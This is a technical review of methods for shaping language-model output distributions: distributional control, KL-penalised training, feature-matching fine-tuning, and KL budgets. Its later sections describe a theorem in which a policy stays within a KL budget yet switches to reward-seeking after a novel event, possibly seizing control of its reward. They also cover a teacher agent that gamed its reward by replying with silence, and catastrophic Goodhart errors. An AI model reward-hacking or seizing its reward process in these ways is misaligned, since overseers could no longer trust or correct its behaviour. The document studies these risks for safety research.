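The tilt also doesn't change how the model writes about women. If 60% of the original model's biographies of women were about actresses, 60% of the tilted distribution's would be too. A user who wants to change that share has to add a feature for it.

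Averaging over prompts can completely hide an imbalance. Suppose a model is trained towards a target of 50% women and gets two prompts equally often. It writes about women 90% of the time when asked for a story about a nurse, and 10% of the time when asked for one about an engineer. Its overall share is already 50%, so the fitted weight is zero and training changes nothing. Balancing both prompts would take a weight of −ln 9 for the nurse prompt and ln 9 for the engineer prompt, but the disco toolkit fits one weight for all prompts.

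Even a 100% target guarantees only what the feature checks. In a summarisation task, Kruszewski and colleagues required each summary to name at least four people, places or organisations, all of them mentioned in the source article. The share of names that came from the source rose from 91% to 94%, and the summaries became slightly more similar to human ones. But a summary could meet this requirement and still reverse who sued whom.

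Kruszewski and colleagues leave the user to choose the features and targets. Training can instead match thousands of features that a network has learned, which reduces reliance on word lists.

### The target behind a KL penalty

Korbak and colleagues show that maximising a reward minus a KL penalty is also distribution matching, with a target that nobody has written down. For a policy π, reward r and penalty strength β,

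average reward − β × KL(π, a) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π, p),

where p(x) = a(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z. The term β × ln Z does not depend on the policy. The best policy is therefore the one with the smallest KL divergence from p, an exponential tilt with the reward as its feature and 1/β as its weight. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as updating a belief, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

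In the biography example, suppose each text about a woman earns a reward of 1. If β is 1/ln 9, or about 0.46, the hidden target is exactly the 50% distribution in the table. A reward for individual texts can therefore produce a set proportion, but only with a KL penalty of the right strength.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a formula for that strength when each answer is either right or wrong. If the original model is right with probability A and the target rate is μ, then

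1/β = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − A)/A).

To reach 90%, β should be 0.23 if the original model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. The same β can therefore set very different targets in different projects. Dymetman, who co-wrote most of the work on distributional control, recommends choosing the target rate and calculating β from it.

### How the choice of divergence changes the result

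KL-penalised training and distributional control can share a target, but they measure the distance to it in opposite directions. KL-penalised training minimises KL(policy ‖ target), while distributional control minimises KL(target ‖ policy). If the model can reproduce the target exactly, both distances are zero there, so the direction does not affect the best solution. Otherwise, the direction determines which errors the model makes.

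*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) compared both directions of KL divergence with total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence on 13 tasks. The method raises or lowers a text's probability according to the ratio of its target probability to its current probability, and the choice of divergence determines how this ratio is used.

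If a text's target probability is ten times its current one, the signal is 10 with the target first and ln 10, or about 2.3, with the policy first. If it is a thousandth of the current one, the signals are 0.001 and −6.9 respectively. These figures omit constants that do not affect the average update. Putting the target first therefore pushes the model to cover texts it gives too little probability, while putting the policy first pushes it away from texts that are unlikely under the target.

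The results mostly fit this explanation. Training with the policy first gave high scores and little variety, and training with the target first gave the opposite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence balanced scores and variety well on every task in the comparison. The differences persisted as the model grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

However, a method does not always do best on the measure it minimises. In the tasks that required a particular word, training with the target first left a larger divergence than the other methods did, even when Go and colleagues measured it with the target first. They suspect that the very large signals for neglected texts made training too noisy.

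They also applied distributional control to GPT-2's texts about religious groups, aiming for equal regard as scored by a classifier. Before training, the average score for texts about Muslims was 67.7% of the score for texts about Christians. Training raised this to 80.1% on average, closing a little over a third of the gap.

### Targets that concentrate on one answer

Reinforcement learning often makes a reasoning model more accurate on its first attempt but less varied over many attempts. Dymetman cites several studies in which the model, given enough attempts, solved fewer problems than it had before training. The training target itself can partly explain this.

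An exponential tilt turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose the original model gives two good answers equal probability, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. The target favours the better answer by e¹, or 2.7 to 1, when β is 0.1, and by e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, when β is 0.01. A model that matched the second target would almost never give the lower-reward answer.

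Equal rewards do not restore variety either. If the original model produces one of two equally good answers 99 times as often as the other, the target keeps that ratio, whatever β is.

Go and colleagues' sentiment task shows how strong the effect can be at an ordinary β of 0.1. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that a classifier gave to positive sentiment, so the target distribution multiplied each text's original probability by the classifier's probability to the tenth power. If the classifier rated one text 90% likely to be positive and another 50% likely, the first text's probability relative to the second grew by a factor of about 350.

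*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that KL regularisation prevents this kind of collapse. But the proof shows only that every answer keeps a nonzero probability if the original model gave it one, and a probability of 1 in 22,000 meets that condition.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising expected reward. A KL penalty works against this loss but doesn't remove its cause, and it needs careful tuning. The paper's remedy divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, which leads the policy to choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. It would then choose the two answers above with probabilities of 53% and 47%.

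FlowRL, Zhu and colleagues' method, also aims for variety but keeps the exponential form. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that FlowRL can still settle on a few answers because it minimises the KL divergence with the policy as the first argument. According to the paper, putting the target first would fix this but would require samples from the target, which nobody can draw directly. Khalifa and colleagues had avoided this problem by weighting samples from another model, but this made training noisier.

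### When the model cannot spread its answers

If rewards are only right or wrong, the tilt preserves the relative odds of correct answers. As β shrinks, the target approaches the original model restricted to its correct answers. Dymetman argues that training can still collapse, because a language model may be unable to represent that distribution but can easily memorise one correct answer.

His example has 27 possible sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last digits agree, and the original model is correct about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each digit based only on the previous one, so at the third digit it has no record of the first. It can always be correct by repeating one digit.

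Training put 97% of the probability on the sequences 000, 111 and 222 when β was 0.2, and on 000 alone when β was 0.1. The model was almost always correct, but its total variation distance from the ideal distribution ended up near 0.67 as β shrank further. Another policy from the same restricted class had a distance of only 0.37.

A second example shows why training leads to the concentrated policy. Of five possible answers, three are correct, and the ideal policy gives them probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and has a total variation distance of 0.07 from the ideal. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer, giving it a distance of 0.54. When β is below about 0.064, the second candidate scores higher on the training objective because its extra five percentage points of accuracy outweigh its larger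 KL penalty.

Dymetman presents this as a likely mechanism but does not prove that it must occur. It may not be the only mechanism, because a less restricted model that could represent the ideal distribution also collapsed when β was small.

Prioritizing the target avoids the collapse but sacrifices accuracy. In the three-digit example, the best policy by that measure spreads its probability widely and is correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the original model.

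## Fine-tuning language models on many features at once

Distributional control needs features that people can name and a program can compute, such as pronouns or words from a list. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses thousands of unnamed features from inside a language model. Its method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), trains a model so that, for each prompt, the average features of its continuations match those of real text.

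They write that, with rich enough features, this training "cannot be fooled by a model that matches some statistics while diverging elsewhere". The method worked well in their experiments, but the averages alone cannot guarantee this because there are far too few of them.

### Matching averages after every prompt

Ordinary training teaches a language model to predict the next token of real text. When the model generates text, it continues from its own tokens, so an early error can lead to situations that training never covered. Jelassi and colleagues therefore compare the model's own continuations with real ones.

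Let y be a real continuation of a prompt and ŷ one that the model writes. A frozen copy of the starting model processes the prompt and a continuation, and its internal activations form a list of numbers, φ. The loss is the average over prompts of

‖E[φ(ŷ)] − E[φ(y)]‖²,

the squared distance between the two average lists.

The training data usually contain only one real continuation of each prompt, so the method uses that continuation's features in place of E[φ(y)]. This raises the expected loss by the variance of the real features. That variance does not depend on the model, so the best model stays the same, but even a perfect model would have a loss above zero.

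Reward Calibration from Demonstration also minimises a squared distance, but it computes the distance for each text separately. EBFT averages the features first, so texts with high and low values of one feature can cancel out, and only the other features can rule out such a mixture.

### One training step

A prompt can be any opening part of a training text. In the coding experiments, each step works as follows:

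1. Take a prompt and the eight tokens that really follow it.
2. Sample four continuations of eight tokens from the model in training.
3. Run the real continuation and the four samples through the frozen network. Record the activations at the last token in three layers, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. Scale each layer's list to length 1 and join the three lists.
4. Give each sample a reward based on these features.
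5. Adjust the model to make samples with higher rewards more likely, using the other samples as a baseline.

In the paper's example, the prompt is "The kids were excited because" and the real text continues "it was the last day of school". The model might instead write that summer break was starting or that the weather was nice. A text of 1,024 tokens provides 127 prompts, eight tokens apart, and a special attention pattern lets the model continue all of them in parallel.

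In its basic form, the reward for sample j is

2 φ(ŷⱼ)·φ(y) − 2 × (average of φ(ŷⱼ)·φ(ŷᵢ) over the other samples i).

The dot product of two lists is large when they are similar, so the first part, the alignment term, rewards similarity to the real continuation. The second part, the diversity term, penalises similarity to the model's other samples.

### Why the reward needs a diversity term

Suppose real text continues a prompt with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A's features are (1, 0) and B's are (0, 1). Averaged over the real continuations, the alignment term is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. If the alignment term were the whole reward, the model would do best by always writing A.

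If the model writes A with probability p, the diversity term subtracts 2p from A's reward and 2(1 − p) from B's. When the model always writes A, A's reward is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8 and B's is 0.8, so training shifts probability towards B. The two rewards are equal when p is 0.6, A's proportion in the real text.

Without the diversity term, the objective is close to that of Reward Calibration from Demonstration. Because all the feature lists in step 3 have the same length, maximising alignment is the same as minimising each text's squared distance from the real features, which favours the single most typical answer.

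When Jelassi and colleagues halved or removed the diversity term and used no other loss, the model's predictions of real text got worse during training. In *Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models*, Drobyshevskiy, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) dropped the corresponding term when training models that refine a whole noisy text instead of writing one token at a time. Results also got worse for one type of these models, and another type collapsed rapidly.

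### Whitening

Some activations are much larger than others or vary together, so they can dominate the loss. Whitening rescales the features to balance their influence, but EBFT has to estimate the scales for thousands of features from only four samples.

Jelassi and colleagues show that the diversity term then counts only exact repeats. It is 0 for a sample that differs from the other three, 1.33 if the sample matches one of them, and 2 if all four are the same. The term penalizes two continuations that differ by one word no more than two that have nothing in common.

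Whitening also weakened the alignment term, so the researchers rescaled that term. They acknowledge that the resulting reward does not explicitly minimise any particular loss, but training with whitening also lowered the original, unwhitened loss. The two most damaging changes they tried were removing whitening and averaging the activations over all tokens instead of using the last token's.

### Equal scores, different distributions

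For the main coding experiment, Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 100,000 programming questions with example solutions. They compared EBFT with ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions and with reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for passing all their unit tests.

The table averages results over three benchmarks. Pass@1 is the share of problems that one sampled program solves, and pass@16 is the share that at least one of 16 programs solves. The last two columns come from held-out example solutions, and lower values are closer to real text.

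| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Cross-entropy | Feature-matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.424 | 0.715 | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.455 | 0.728 | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| EBFT | 0.510 | 0.771 | 0.207 | 0.258 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.510 | 0.752 | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.529 | 0.749 | 0.389 | 0.402 |

EBFT and reinforcement learning both reached 0.510 at pass@1, but EBFT moved the model closer to the example solutions, while reinforcement learning moved it further away.

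Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens of real text, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the text before it. The cross-entropy of 0.207 nats per token under EBFT corresponds to a typical probability of 81%, and the 0.774 after reinforcement learning corresponds to 46%. At those rates, a real stretch of eight tokens would have a probability of about 19% under EBFT and 0.2% after reinforcement learning.

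Cross-entropy also equals the entropy of the real text plus the KL divergence from the real text's distribution to the model's. The entropy is the same for every model, so the differences in the table are differences in divergence. Compared with the original model, reinforcement learning increased the divergence by 0.436 nats per token, and EBFT reduced it by 0.131.

A higher divergence is not in itself harmful. Suppose programmers write a certain loop in two equally good ways, half the time each. A model that uses the first way 99% of the time is always right, but its cross-entropy on that choice is 2.31 nats, compared with 0.69 for a model that copies the programmers' habits. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) similarly criticises ordinary fine-tuning for penalising any departure from the one solution in the data, even a correct one. It adds that two models can give the training solutions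 the same probability and still differ widely in how often they write wrong answers.

### Did the divergence do any damage?

In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), a shorter account of the work, Jelassi and colleagues conclude from the rise in cross-entropy that reinforcement learning produced "a worse language model". Their full paper also prints some failed outputs. On a task to add up the digits of the largest prime number in a list, the model trained with reinforcement learning wrote a program that called the function is_prime without defining it. On another task, the logic was right but extra text in the output stopped the program from running. The model trained with EBFT solved both tasks.

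Similar failures appeared in translation, where reinforcement learning rewarded word overlap with a reference translation. Given "Then there are no more available rooms", the model trained this way left out the negation in its French translation, then added a version in Portuguese. The EBFT model kept the negation but translated "rooms" as "spaces".

These examples are weak evidence that the divergence caused harm. A program that fails its tests already counts against pass@1, and the two methods tie on that measure. The original model also called the undefined function and appended translations into other languages, so reinforcement learning may have failed to remove those habits. Reinforcement learning had a higher pass@1 than EBFT on problems in eight other programming languages (0.502 versus 0.488). Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.406 on those problems, below the original model's 0.433.

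There is better evidence of a downside when the models get repeated attempts. EBFT ties at pass@1 but leads at pass@16, which suggests that its programs are more varied. In translation, the word-overlap score for the best of 16 attempts from reinforcement learning fell during the second half of training.

The comparison also depends on the reinforcement learning setup. Jelassi and colleagues did not use a KL penalty, which is the usual way to limit divergence. When they first fine-tuned the model on the example solutions, reinforcement learning reached the highest pass@1 in the table with a cross-entropy only 0.051 above the original model's. However, a second set of results in the paper gives different cross-entropies for the same methods: 0.524 for the original model, 0.326 for EBFT, 0.806 for reinforcement learning and 0.713 for reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. The order is the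 same, but here fine-tuning first removes only a third of the increase from reinforcement learning. Jelassi and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

### Equal matches, different scores

The reverse also happened in a second experiment, where the model learned from 40,000 samples of raw Python code. The samples had no questions or tests, so reinforcement learning on unit tests was impossible. EBFT and ordinary fine-tuning ended with almost the same cross-entropy (0.499 and 0.501) and feature-matching loss (0.320 and 0.321), but EBFT scored 0.524 at pass@1, compared with 0.467 for ordinary fine-tuning.

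The two models were equally close to real code by both measures, but one solved nearly six more problems in every hundred. Both measures average over raw code, whereas the benchmarks require a program that does a particular job, so models that match on the measures can still score differently on the benchmarks.

For translation, Jelassi and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 100,000 sentence pairs. On a standard automatic measure of translation quality, EBFT scored 0.725, ordinary fine-tuning 0.717 and reinforcement learning 0.697. EBFT's lead was larger on Reddit comments full of slang and typos, where it scored 0.737 and the other two about 0.70. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the feature-matching loss from 0.637 to 0.690, while EBFT lowered it to 0.578.

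### Can a model fool rich features?

If features are "rich enough" only when equal averages imply equal distributions, then by definition no policy can match the target's averages on rich enough features and still have a different distribution. Jelassi and colleagues hypothesise that their features come close to meeting this condition.

They give a simple case where the condition holds. If continuations are one token long and each token in the vocabulary has its own feature, the features' averages are the tokens' probabilities, so matching them fixes the whole distribution. Doing the same for eight-token continuations would take one feature for every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is 100,000⁸, or 10⁴⁰, features.

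EBFT matches the averages of thousands of features. The distribution over continuations of each prompt has 10⁴⁰ dimensions, so matching even 10,000 averages would leave nearly all of them free. A vocabulary of only 1,000 tokens would still allow 10²⁴ continuations. By the theorem on extreme points that Henrion and colleagues studied, some distribution over at most 10,001 continuations has exactly the same 10,000 averages as real text. A model with that distribution would have no feature-matching loss on that prompt, but it would never produce most of the continuations people might write. The averages alone therefore aren't enough to recover the real distribution exactly.

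Even if every text has different features, matching their average does not determine the distribution of texts. A car with a mean speed of 50 may always drive at 50, or spend half its time at 0 and half at 100. Drobyshevskiy and colleagues match the whole distribution of features instead of only the average. Their measure is zero only if the two feature distributions are equal. But it compares the features of individual tokens, and they note that they have not established that such a match identifies the distribution of whole texts.

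Matching average features constrains a model much more where real text is predictable. Each layer's features form a vector of length 1, and an average of such vectors can have length 1 only if they are all the same. So if a prompt has just one real continuation, a model whose average features match exactly must produce those features in every sample. A target of 0% or 100% has the same effect. Code has many such places, such as the rest of a variable's name, so matching probably constrains a coding model more than the number of dimensions suggests.

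### What else keeps the model close to real text

EBFT starts from a model that already writes plausible text, and each update only raises or lowers the probability of continuations the model has sampled. Jelassi and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty, the best solution is an exponential tilt of the starting model. They did not use the penalty in their experiments, so this result applies to a close variant of the method they tested.

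The EBFT model in the table was also trained on ordinary cross-entropy, with a small weight. Only the real distribution minimises cross-entropy, so in theory adding this term makes the real distribution the only minimiser of the combined loss, however poor the features are. But training without the term gave about the same accuracy, and cross-entropy still fell to about 0.25, below the 0.289 from ordinary fine-tuning.

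The network imposes another limit. One set of weights has to handle every prompt, so training is unlikely to find a separate set of 10,001 continuations for each. Changes that improve the match across a huge number of prompts probably have to be general improvements. This is unproven, and it may not hold for a property that the features barely measure.

Two further tests suggest that rich features explain little of the success. Replacing the frozen network's weights with random ones hurt results only modestly, and taking the features from a model with 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion did not help. Whitening may be part of the reason. The diversity term only counts exact repeats, and a random network can detect those as well as a trained one.

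### Eight features with names

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) instead compares answers on just eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. Its critic, which trains alongside the model as in GAIL, is a simple formula that combines these features, their squares and their products.

After ordinary fine-tuning on 4,000 example answers, some for adults and some for children, a 3-billion-parameter model's answers won 79.0% of decided comparisons with the original model's. Further training with the critic raised this to 85.8%, whereas further training to maximise the helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered it to 73.8%. Making the scores resemble those of the examples therefore worked better than maximising them.

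Wiliński and colleagues warn that a short list of features does not prevent reward over-optimisation. But it lets people check which features produce a high reward, which is how the team found a shortcut involving length. EBFT uses thousands of unnamed activations, so a developer cannot easily tell which property of the text is still mismatched.

### Costs and limits

EBFT is slow because the model must generate new text at every step. One pass through the coding questions took about 36 hours. Ordinary fine-tuning took half an hour on one H100 graphics processor, and reinforcement learning took 28 hours on two. Jelassi and colleagues describe their EBFT code as under-optimised, and it lacked the fast text-generation software they used for reinforcement learning. They recommend EBFT as a final stage after ordinary training.

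The continuations are also very short, at eight tokens for code and four for translation. After each one, training returns to a prompt made of real text, so the model is never trained to recover from an error it made a hundred tokens earlier. Even so, when the researchers measured the feature-matching loss on longer continuations, EBFT still had the lowest loss of the three methods, and its lead grew as the continuations got longer.

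On HumanEval, one of the three coding benchmarks, EBFT raised the score from 0.35 to 0.49 for the smallest model, from 0.37 to 0.60 for a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 0.55 to 0.69 for the largest, which had 7 billion. Drobyshevskiy and colleagues have since applied their related method to models with 16 billion parameters, which could then generate more tokens at once with similar or higher accuracy.

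No independent replication of EBFT seems to have appeared yet. In *New fine-tuning of language models*, a Microsoft Research talk, Lara and Domingo-Enrich report that the company already uses the method internally, but they give no results from that use.

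## Staying close to a reference model under a KL budget

Matching the averages of thousands of features still leaves most of a distribution unconstrained. A limit on the KL divergence from a reference model constrains the whole distribution, and at zero divergence the policy and the reference model are identical. But training has to change a model to improve it, so developers permit some divergence, and even a small amount can allow a drastic change in behaviour.

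### What ten nats can buy

Suppose the reference model behaves in a certain way with probability q. As with a 100% target in distributional control, the cheapest way to make that behaviour certain is to drop every text without it and keep the relative odds of the rest. Each remaining text becomes 1/q times as likely, so the KL divergence, with the policy as the first argument, is

ln(1/q) = −ln q.

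With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can always show any behaviour that the reference model shows once in 22,026 texts, since e¹⁰ is about 22,026. With 20 nats, it can do the same for a behaviour that the reference model shows once in 485 million texts.

The total divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens averages only about 0.04 nats per token. A developer who watches only this average could miss a complete change of behaviour. Training usually applies the penalty at each token too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this penalty as a weight β times the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the token, while the reward usually arrives at the end of the text.

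An occasional disaster is cheaper still. Raising an event's probability from q to p costs at least

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Turning a one-in-a-million disaster into a 1% risk therefore costs only 0.08 nats.

By the same formula, a budget of 10 nats allows an event that the reference model produces once in 10²⁰ texts to reach a probability of at most 23%. A finite budget rules out an event completely only if the reference model gives it zero probability, and language models normally give every possible text some probability.

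### Why an ideal imitator leaves room for bad behaviour

The reference model is usually trained to imitate people's writing. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) asked how well a KL budget works when the imitation is as good as the data allow. Their ideal imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the demonstrator's actions. It gives shorter programs more weight at the start, then shifts weight towards the programs that predict best. No real computer can run this method, called Solomonoff induction, exactly.

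Their main theorem shows that a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward at a small KL cost, however safe the demonstrator is. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator. Write a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on pursues reward.
2. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so the data cannot favour either one. If the second is Δ bits longer, it has 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
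3. Every program has such a twin. After the event, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts reward-seeking behaviour.
4. A policy can copy the imitator until the event and then seek reward. By the arithmetic above, the switch costs at most −ln 2^−Δ, or about 0.69Δ nats.

Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward and one number related to the reward level the policy aims for, plus a fixed amount for a search procedure. If Δ were 100 bits, the switch would add at most 69 nats of KL divergence over the rest of the agent's existence, however long that was.

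More training data helps very little, because as the data grow, the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen increases more slowly than any unbounded computable function. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that such a policy fits within the KL budget, but not whether training would find it. The result is worrying only if getting nearly maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for a very capable agent, which might secure its reward by taking control of the process that assigns it.

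### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues then tested part of this argument on a language model. Their agent plays a teacher in a written conversation. The open-weight model Mixtral writes the student's replies and is also the reference model. A sentiment classifier scores each reply from 0 to 1, and the score is the teacher's reward. The conversation ends after 256 tokens.

A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it after finding a rewarding strategy or never learned much at all. The researchers therefore designed the policy so that it could not exceed its KL budget for the conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. The 10-nat results thus describe only well-optimised agents, not the full range of outcomes from training at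 that budget.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5 while using very few tokens. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies. With 10 nats, it could not make empty replies reliable, but it used almost its whole budget moving in that direction and had moderate success.

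Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. After several blank lines, Mixtral itself is likely to produce more, so staying silent adds almost no further divergence. The researchers also retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total KL budget. This halved the average divergence per token, but for the same reason, the share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20.

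GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher with the smaller budget:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral v. 10-nat teacher | 84.7% v. 15.3% | 71.0% v. 29.0% |
| Mixtral v. 20-nat teacher | 88.7% v. 11.3% | 96.0% v. 4.0% |
| 10-nat v. 20-nat teacher | 82.3% v. 17.7% | 85.7% v. 14.3% |

The experiment supports the claim that an imitator gives some probability to simple, unhuman behaviour, and that an optimiser can amplify that behaviour with little KL divergence. It does not test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons peculiar to this reward. The agent also did not need to wait for an unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues say that the model and the training were both too weak to show the full failure the theorem describes, and the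 only damage here was that the teacher seemed condescending.

### Close to the imitation, far from the person

The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps meeting remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the human text Mixtral had learned from. They did not measure this second divergence, but such a gap is possible because KL divergence does not behave like distance. Two towns that are each 1 km from a third are at most 2 km apart, but KL divergence has no equivalent limit.

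Suppose a trusted employee never deletes a colleague's files, but a model trained to imitate her does so 1% of the time. Training minimizes KL(employee ‖ model), which here is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. The KL budget instead limits KL(policy ‖ model). A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it, but KL(policy ‖ employee) is infinite because the policy sometimes does what she never does. With a budget of about 4.6 nats, the policy could delete the files every time.

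Total variation distance does obey the rule about towns, but Cohen and colleagues find it worse for this purpose. They prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximise expected reward become more likely, even if the reference is the trusted person herself. Moving 1% of the probability to an unthinkable action counts the same towards the limit as moving it to a common one, so an optimiser moves as much probability as the limit allows to the actions with the highest expected reward.

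The better measure depends on the harm. A total variation limit directly bounds the change in an average loss, but a limit of 0.01 permits a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe that the trusted person would never cause.

Real imitators can also have the opposite fault and be too confident in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to predict an expert's movements as a bell curve around a best guess. Away from the demonstrations, the curve narrowed almost to a point. The KL penalty includes the term

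(difference between the two policies' average actions)² / (2 × variance of the reference policy).

For a difference of 0.1, this term is 0.5 nats when the reference policy's standard deviation is 0.1, and 50 nats when it is 0.01. When the standard deviation is small, the penalty therefore keeps the agent close to a poor guess in the places where the imitation is least reliable. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a statistical model that becomes less certain away from the data, and agents learned simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks much better. But that uncertainty also reduces the penalty for unusual actions, which is the loophole that Cohen and colleagues warn about.

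### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. The imitator, which Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda had designed earlier, keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it.

Suppose two models of the employee remain plausible in an unfamiliar situation:

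| Action | First model | Second model | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Call a colleague | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| Delete the files | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 30% |

If the true description of the employee is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than she would. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from her, so a policy that stays within a KL budget relative to the imitator also stays within that budget relative to her. If she would never delete the files, a policy within any finite budget won't delete them either. The set can be made wide enough to include the true description with any probability below 1, but a wider set leads to more disagreement and more requests.

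The main drawback is that a person has to be available to answer requests. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubes of the probability of asking at each step add up to a finite total over unlimited time, so the probability falls towards zero. But it can fall slowly. A probability of 1/√t at step t meets this condition and still gives about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

Nobody has tested the remedy, because the imitator requires an impossible amount of computation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set, but they hesitate to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the group might miss a plausible description of the person. They also expect any method that rules out radically inhuman behaviour to give up some of what a superhuman system could do.

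### Rare, enormous scoring errors

A KL budget can also fail because of the kind of error in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as true value plus an error and examines how often the error is huge. An error is light-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a threshold t falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as e^−t, and heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than every exponential, as 1/t³ does.

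The proof raises the total probability of outcomes above t to c/t, for some constant c, while keeping their relative odds the same. This raises the average by roughly c or more. The table shows the result for c = 10.

| Chance of an error above t | t | Raised to | Rise in average reward | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy) | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1/t³ (heavy) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
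| e^−t (light) | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| e^−t (light) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 |

Aiming for rarer errors does not reduce the divergence needed for a given gain in average reward when the tail is light, but reduces it almost to zero when the tail is heavy. If the policy raises the probability to t^−0.8 instead of c/t, the average reward grows without limit as t increases, while the divergence still shrinks to zero. All of this reward can be error, so the true value need not rise. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

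Light-tailed errors do much less damage when they are independent of true value. Suppose both are normally distributed, and the error has three times the standard deviation of true value. With a KL budget of 10 nats, the policy that maximizes measured reward raises it by 14.1 standard deviations of true value. True value itself rises by only 1.4 standard deviations, but a budget of 40 nats would double both gains. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit.

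The same contrast appears when an agent picks at random among outcomes that score above a threshold, as some satisficers would. If the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, outcomes accepted at very high thresholds are on average no better than outcomes drawn without a threshold.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling, to find out which case applies in practice. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but its scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model also looked normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only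 about 0.02.

These results suggest that both models' errors are light-tailed, although no search can cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light tails also don't rule out high scores without high quality, because real errors probably depend on true value. In one example from the paper, the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only for answers of middling quality, so those answers get almost all of the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under strong optimisation.

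Like Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the theorem for heavy tails shows only that bad policies fit within the budget. Kwa and colleagues expect the reward and the divergence to grow together under an ordinary penalty, which might still allow real improvement. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. Capping the reward would prevent the problem but can create another. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

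### Charging more for extreme changes

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, so making an event ten million times as likely adds only 16 to the logarithm. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself, then takes the logarithm. For the heavy-tailed error in the table, it gives 11.5 nats at a threshold of 1,000 and 18.4 at a million, so rarer errors now produce a larger divergence. Higher orders average higher powers of the ratio, and as the order approaches 1, Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence.

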